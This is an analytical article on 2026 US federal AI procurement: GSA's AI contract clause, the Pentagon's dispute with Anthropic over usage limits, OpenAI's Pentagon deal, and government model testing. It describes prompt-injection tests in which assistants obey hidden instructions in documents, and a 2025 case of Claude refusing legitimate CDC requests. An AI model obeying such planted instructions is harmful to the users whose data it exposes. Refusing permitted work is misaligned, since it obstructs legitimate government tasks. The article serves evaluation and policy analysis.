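| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities", a phrase GSA did not define | Contracts in which a language model processes government data; common products such as word processors exempt | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; document tools included, contractors' internal tools excluded |
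| License | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower, according to PSC | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, as in March |
| Refusals | None based on the vendor's discretionary policies | No ban in PolicyRisk's list | No ban in Will's account |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept, "commercial efforts" removed | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
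| Testing | Government may run its own benchmarks; vendor must supply the tools | Government may run automated assessments at any time | Government may run its own benchmarks; vendor must use "best efforts" to supply the tools |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a change that materially weakens guardrails or truthfulness | Notice of a "material change" | Within 7 days of identifying the change, as in March |
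| Flowdown | Main contractor answers for whoever provides the AI | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Remedies | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; no cap on decommissioning costs | Suspension as in March; costs capped at a percentage the contracting officer chooses | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |

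Decommissioning costs are what an agency spends to remove a system after terminating the contract because of the vendor's failure. On a $2 million order, the vendor would now owe at most $500,000 of these costs.

### Which objections changed the text

Contractors objected early to the clause's scope. Under the March draft, a consulting firm that used a chatbot to edit a report might have had to disclose the chatbot and take responsibility for its developer's conduct. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to agencies, proposed sorting AI into tiers and excluding tools that only help a contractor do its work. GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause applies only when the government is buying AI. However, the June draft had exempted common products such as word processors, while the final clause expressly covers document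 and productivity tools that include a language model.

Flowdown terms also changed a good deal. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) warned that the June draft would reach companies throughout the supply chain, including some with no part in the main contract. This was awkward for developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download, since they may not know a contractor is using their model. Nvidia told GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause takes that approach.

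Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft had also objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They got a partial concession, in that a main contractor need not pass the terms on foreign control down to the developer of a fully open model, meaning one whose code and training data are public as well as its weights. Most of the best-known open models do not qualify, because only their weights are public.

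Industry and civil-society groups both opposed the neutrality requirement. In June GSA had made it stricter by removing the words "commercial efforts" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that integrators, who build products around other companies' models, cannot guarantee that those models are neutral (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, named the neutrality principles as a key concern in a joint letter to GSA.

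GSA then cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, welcomed the change in an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She thinks the changes show that the requirement is unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. GSA could not drop the requirement entirely because the executive order still binds agencies. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request.

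The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants agencies to test for bias but told Will that the phrase is unclear, and fears that officials could use it to reject a vendor over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology agrees that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but thinks the earlier drafts left more room for this. That seems right, because under the March draft officials could have alleged a breach of contract, not just tested the model.

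Tillipman's own proposal had the clearest influence on GSA. At a listening session in July, she suggested a test for deciding which records about the government's use of AI need protection. For example, a vendor's logs might show that one office had suddenly begun asking about a particular port, which could reveal a plan even if no single query did. GSA's new definition of "government usage context" uses almost the same criteria as her test.

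Other requests failed. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. PSC asked GSA to phase it in, but GSA made it mandatory about three weeks after issuing it. ACT asked GSA in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) to replace the "material change" wording, but the duty to give notice still depends on the word "material". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of government work.

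### How much do the terms on behavior demand?

The clause requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it gives priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Compliance depends on the vendor's effort rather than the model's accuracy, so a careful vendor complies even if its model is often wrong. The best evidence of effort would be records of training and testing, which the vendor keeps. The clause doesn't require anyone to measure the error rate, and it sets no limit on it. The duty also fits integrators badly, because they can configure a model but had no part in designing or training it.

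GSA seems to have made an editing mistake in the same sentence. The March version required the AI system to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information was incomplete. The current version says the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty", but GSA presumably doesn't want the company's staff to add caveats to the model's answers. It is also unclear whether this "must" is absolute or requires only reasonable efforts, which would be easier to defend for a vendor whose model confidently invented a regulation.

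A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes answers less accurate. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. An agency can use the notice to judge how thorough the evaluation was.

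But the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. If a vendor updates its model on 1 March and discovers the weaker guardrails on 20 March, it has until 27 March to report them, and staff may have used the weaker model for almost four weeks. A vendor that doesn't check for such changes may never have to report one. The March draft also required vendors to evaluate outputs regularly against verified facts, which would partly close this gap, but it didn't specify a test, so a vendor could choose an easy one. The vendor also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. GSA did not define "material" in March, and the term is not among the new definitions described in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

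Of these terms, the government's right to run its own assessments is the strongest basis for an evaluation standard. Agencies may test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else they choose, so the benefits agency could test a model on its 1,000 claim files with hidden instructions. Zava stresses that the agency can test the production system as the vendor has configured it for government users. Filters and settings can make that system behave quite differently from the model the developer tested.

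In the March draft, GSA kept its benchmarks confidential and had no duty to show them to the vendor. Secrecy stops a vendor from tuning its model to the test, but it also makes it hard for the vendor to fix a problem or dispute a result. The law firm PilieroMazza reported that the June draft would make the government disclose enough for the vendor to fix the problem. This seems a sensible compromise, since an agency can describe a type of failure without handing over its test files.

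However, the right to test is optional, and the clause sets no passing score. An agency without the staff to build a test gains little from the right unless GSA or CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, does the work. A bad result has no automatic consequence. If the assistant obeys 40 of the 1,000 hidden instructions, that is worse than the agency wanted, but the vendor has not clearly broken any promise, because it promised reasonable efforts and no particular rate.

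The agency can still suspend use of the model. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which suggested that a performance issue was required. The final wording lets the government suspend use "at any time", so an agency need not prove a breach or a fault. This makes suspension the easiest remedy to use after a worrying test. But it gives the vendor no standard to meet, and an official could use it against a model for political reasons. An agency that relies on the assistant every day will also hesitate to switch it off. Termination for cause is slower. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

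An agent's final answer may not show the steps it took, so the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved and the models it used, but only where the system performs and records those functions. If the benefits assistant recommended a suspicious payment, the record might show which uploaded document it had read just before, which can help an investigator find the hidden instruction. The record cannot prove why the model followed that instruction, and GSA concedes that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

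GSA did not ask vendors to sign a statement that their models are safe, partly for a legal reason. According to the memo by Koses, GSA's regulations may not require a contractor to certify something, in the sense of attesting to it, unless a federal statute allows it. This rule may explain a small edit in the clause. Under GSA's March draft, contractors had to "certify" that they had deleted government data at the end of a contract, while the final clause calls for written documentation of the deletion.

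A main contractor can still use signed statements from its subcontractors as part of its evidence of compliance, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. For an integrator that buys access to someone else's model, much of the evidence about the model may therefore be the developer's own statements. Main contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

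### If refusals fall by a tenth

Suppose the benefits agency bought its assistant under the new clause, and the vendor updates the model halfway through the contract. The agency has a test of 1,000 requests. In 500 of them, a caseworker asks for something improper, such as a neighbor's claim file. The other 500 are legitimate but sensitive, such as a request to summarize a claim that describes a violent assault. The old version refused 500 requests in all. The new one refuses 450, a tenth fewer. At least two quite different updates could produce that result:

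| Refusals | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper requests (of 500) | 450 | 450 | 400 |
| Legitimate requests (of 500) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 450 | 450 |

Update A is an improvement because the assistant blocks as many improper requests as before and no longer refuses legitimate ones. No guardrail has become weaker, so the vendor has nothing to report under the seven-day rule. With Update B, the assistant grants 100 improper requests instead of 50, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce in a test of this size.

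The agency has a good case that Update B is a "material" change, because if it knew about the extra failures it might well keep the old version or restrict who can use the new one. The vendor could answer that the assistant still refuses 80% of improper requests, that access controls would stop a caseworker from opening the neighbor's file anyway, or that its own larger test showed hardly any change. The clause sets no numerical threshold for a material change.

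The vendor may also fail to notice. Customers complain about needless refusals, so a company that tracks only total refusals could easily record Update B as progress. The seven-day period would not start until someone separated the improper requests from the legitimate ones. If the vendor knew and stayed silent, it would have broken its duty to give notice, and it might also have to report that violation to the government within 72 hours.

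Whether or not the change is material, a vendor replacing one model with another must also use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one before the switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency could then run its 1,000 requests on both and find the problem before any caseworker did. But the vendor names its own versions, and it might not regard a small update to the same model as a replacement.

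The timetable changes if the agency bought the assistant from an integrator and an outside developer retires the model. The integrator then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. An integrator that used its full five business days would have told the agency on 7 October. That would have left 54 days before the retirement, enough for a 30-day trial if the agency had its test ready and got access to the successor promptly.

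If the agency finds Update B's failures, it can suspend the assistant immediately, but the clause gives it no clear right to demand the old version back. It would do better to agree with the vendor in advance on a numerical threshold for a material change. GSA's March draft expressly allowed an agency and a vendor to add to the change-notice terms in an individual order. They could agree, for example, that a change is material if the model refuses at least 25 fewer of the agency's 500 improper requests. An unchanged model that refuses about 90% of such requests would meet that threshold by chance in at most about one comparison in 200, while Update B, which refuses 50 fewer, would easily meet it.

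## Who decides what a model may refuse to do for the government?

GSA wanted to be warned if a vendor weakened its model's guardrails. The Pentagon, by contrast, thought in early 2026 that AI companies were placing too many limits on military use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The case was still before the courts in late November.

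In her 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three kinds of limit on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the safeguards could not block anything and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so the usage policy was only a promise by the customer.

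### The January memo

In a 9 January memo setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Under such language, the government may use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's policy says. Defense One (2026) explains that a military use of AI then has to meet only the general legal standard for force, not a higher one for machines. GSA's March draft would have extended this permission to civilian agencies. Tillipman thinks the phrase about usage policies also covers technical limits, such as filters and refusals learned in training.

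Hegseth wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and told officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A vendor's ability to meet that schedule would be a primary criterion in future purchases. A new board could waive any requirement not set by statute. The only benchmark of model behavior he ordered was for "objectivity", so the memo set no standard for how reliably the models must work.

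### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won one of the Pentagon's four prototype agreements for frontier AI, worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's military usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

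By Lin's account, the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In fall 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not give up the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company believed that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

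Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

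The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

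### What the Pentagon feared

Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo on 2 March. He feared that a company with strong views on military AI could disable its model or change how it behaved during an operation. That would seriously endanger troops who depended on the model, however good the company's reasons.

The evidence did not support this fear. Claude Gov does not change once installed, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. The government stopped defending the claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

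The second worry is harder to dismiss, because a test can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers at a hearing in May to forget about a real-time kill switch, since the model would still be unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But every frontier model has this problem, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than the others'.

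The government's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic. Its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", and the government pointed to three incidents. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice, but the incident shows that a vendor's safeguards can accidentally obstruct legitimate government work. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Finally, Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to the two bans. If so, the Pentagon was right to object, because a commander under attack may not have time to call.

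It is unclear how "any lawful use" language would have helped against tampering. The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. A vendor that accepts every lawful use could do the same. To reduce that risk, the Pentagon would need better tests of each new version, or a vendor it trusts more.

### Two courts, two answers

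Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. It challenged the designation under the first law, along with the orders of 27 February, before Lin in California. It challenged the exclusion under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it publicly, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin took to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to show that he considered milder measures, as the law requires.

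Lin doubted that the officials believed their own explanation. Only days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after his memo. By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and the Pentagon could still choose another vendor by lawful means.

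The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

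CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

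If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do on them. But it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and other agencies cannot rely on the president's order to drop Anthropic.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post of 27 February. It accepted "any lawful use" and tied surveillance and autonomous weapons to laws and Pentagon policies "as they exist today". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March after a public backlash that included an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. The main amendment bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its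 services.

Tillipman examines two qualifiers in that sentence, either of which could greatly weaken it. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, the answer might include a detailed profile of the dealer's cousin in Ohio. The analyst did not set out to monitor an American, so the Pentagon could argue that the surveillance was unintentional, even if this happened thousands of times. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or at least requiring controls when they occur.

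The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could stress that the law also forbids such surveillance, or it could limit the ban to what the law already forbids. For example, an agency might buy location records and have the model combine them into profiles of thousands of Americans, which government lawyers might consider legal. The contract could still prohibit this under the first reading, but under the second it would add nothing to the law. Tillipman considers the second reading more likely because the rest of the published wording also relies on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

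| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Existing law and Pentagon policy apply |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wanted to keep a say | The government, at least at first |
| Can the company see how the model is used? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
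| Can the company block a use? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI therefore has much stronger technical control, although its wording is weaker. OpenAI says it can update the filters around its cloud-only model at any time and that staff with security clearances are involved. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted this structure because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable the model during an operation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the filters, which, if OpenAI has described them accurately, give it more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

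The published wording does not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and hoped the government would work with OpenAI because its models were good, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. That competition would limit OpenAI's ability to insist on safeguards the government disliked.

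### Can a contract settle the question?

Tillipman calls this approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it cannot settle questions about surveillance or lethal force. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so another vendor can accept different limits. The parties negotiate in private and can change the terms without a vote, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days.

Enforcement is also weak. The government first decides what is lawful and acts on that decision. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that disagrees usually has to keep working and seek money later, and a ruling may take months or years. Other transaction agreements don't include that process unless the parties write one in. The vendor may also be unable to withdraw the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic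 had told the military to stop using it during operations in Iran.

In June, Tillipman added that such contracts are weak at constraining the government but very effective at controlling its suppliers. The Anthropic dispute fits this description, because the Pentagon could threaten a large part of Anthropic's business and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected the company's two bans.

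The best reply is that elected governments, not vendors, should set the limits on lawful use. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. Another vendor might set limits that civil libertarians dislike, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally. Because so few companies make frontier models, a limit they all adopted would work much like a law that nobody had voted for. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

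This is a good argument against letting vendors make policy, and Tillipman would accept much of it, since she wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. It is a weaker argument for "any lawful use", because where Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, that language leaves the decision to the executive branch, and the officials who want to use the model also judge whether the use is legal. The argument also does not justify punishing a company that declines to sell, since a refusal does not block the government when it can use another supplier. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Hegseth said he had many suppliers to choose from.

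### A lawful use can still go wrong

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for banning the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude would make mistakes. The Pentagon could test that claim, and a better model might overcome the objection. Much of Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

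A buyer can reject a vendor's limits on use and still need a reliable model. Suppose the Army wants a model to find enemy trucks in drone footage. "Any lawful use" settles whether the vendor can object, but the Army still needs to know whether the model mistakes one school bus in a hundred for a truck. Hegseth overlooks this difference in his remark about imperfect alignment, because an imperfectly aligned model may also fail to do what the troops ask.

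Refusals make it harder to keep the two issues apart. An analyst may need a model to summarize a captured bomb-making manual, and a refusal would be useless. But if the manual contains a hidden instruction to send the analyst's notes elsewhere, the model should refuse that instruction. As with the benefits agency's assistant, a fall in total refusals could hide a weakened safeguard. A safer contract would list the lawful tasks the model must perform and set a separate limit on how often it may obey hidden instructions.

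President Trump addressed both issues on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people saw this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

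Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense reports that these could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos. So the government can keep buying from a company it otherwise considers unacceptable if the model is useful enough, much as NASA kept supporting Starliner because it wanted a second supplier.

The same memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defined reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives. Steerability is close to alignment, though the objectives would be the government's. He ordered the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October, for review before any publication. The memorandum does not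 set a failure rate for any task. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum only pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

It is unclear how OpenAI's filters fit these rules. If government approval is enough to let a vendor block requests, the Pentagon could approve the filters in advance. If not, OpenAI may have to give up the control it presents as its main safeguard.

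The rule on changes could also help with evaluation. Under GSA's clause, a civilian agency may learn of a weaker guardrail only after its staff have used the new version for weeks. If the Pentagon enforces NSPM-11, a vendor will need approval before making any material change, which will give testers a chance to examine the new version first. But testers may have little time, because Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

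## Who tests the models, and what can a buyer learn from the tests?

Every frontier developer tests its own models. An agency can ask for the results but usually lacks the staff, equipment and classified information to check them. The benefits agency could write its 1,000 claim files with hidden instructions because its caseworkers know what claim files look like, but it could not find out whether the same model can hack into a bank. Tillipman adds that no agency wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyber incident, so officials prefer to rely on a central assessment, as they do for cloud security.

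Few organizations can run the harder tests. In the US government, the main ones are CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing office) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Britain has the AI Security Institute. Private evaluators also test models, usually by arrangement with the developer.

### CAISI's work and the halt to publication

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff evaluate the companies' models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models.

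The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. CAISI had to take it down while the White House worked on an executive order, according to a person cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish the research, partly because developers of models and benchmarks can use it.

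Five months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, and this raised concerns about their independence.

Some of its work on methods still reaches the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI released in October through a partnership with the office, now called CAISSI. In November the office asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. An agency can learn how to test a model from such documents, but it needs test results to choose between two models.

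Civilian agencies can get more direct help through USAi, a platform GSA launched in 2025 where their staff can try out chatbots, coding tools and document summarizers. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). The platform was free at first, but GSA has decided to charge for it (GovWin IQ, *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*).

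CAISI agreed in March 2026 to support USAi under a memorandum with GSA. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring how well it works afterward. CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. This federal work is the closest to what the benefits agency needs because CAISI and GSA want to test models on the tasks that agencies do. NIST did not announce a passing score or a plan to publish the results.

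NIST opened a separate testbed in July. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, which keeps a model from scoring well by memorizing the answers. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the first three tasks all involve analyzing images, so the testbed cannot yet help an agency that wants a chatbot.

In May, the White House considered a much broader plan. It would have required the Pentagon to safety-test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). President Trump left this requirement out of the order he signed on 2 June.

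### The June 2026 executive order

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary arrangement for early access to models.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the test, a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the score above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but Trump gave CAISI itself no role.

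The NSA's director then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer can ask for this decision while still working on the model, but the director can also make it without a request. In Breaking Defense, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that a company can be given the label even if it declines to hand over its model. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right of appeal.

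The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before public release, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let organizations such as hospitals and banks strengthen their defenses before criminals have similar tools.

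Trump said that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way, because he cited no statute that would allow it.

The government has other powers, however. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until the company had improved their security. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. That description seems fair for that summer, because although OpenAI could have refused in principle,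 it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### What happened after the August deadline

The White House finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*.

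People briefed on the framework have described parts of it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights are not released, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices will review each model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses the model. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. This helps buyers because the government will test a version similar to the one they buy, but it leaves developers little time to fix a serious problem.

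Models with open weights are excluded. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

It is unclear which companies have submitted a model. According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but they may not have submitted anything yet. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not identify any company that had provided an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

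Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, told Nolan that the result could be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

### Why a designation does not certify safety

A buyer can learn from the NSA's designation that a model is very good at hacking. Suppose the benefits agency is choosing between two assistants. The first is an excellent hacker but obeys only 2 of the agency's 1,000 hidden instructions. The second can hardly break into anything but obeys 60. The NSA might designate the first and would have no reason to designate the second, even though the first is much safer for reading claim files.

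The lack of a designation is even harder to interpret. The NSA may have tested the model and found it weak, or may never have tested it. The threshold is classified, so a buyer cannot tell how close the model came to it.

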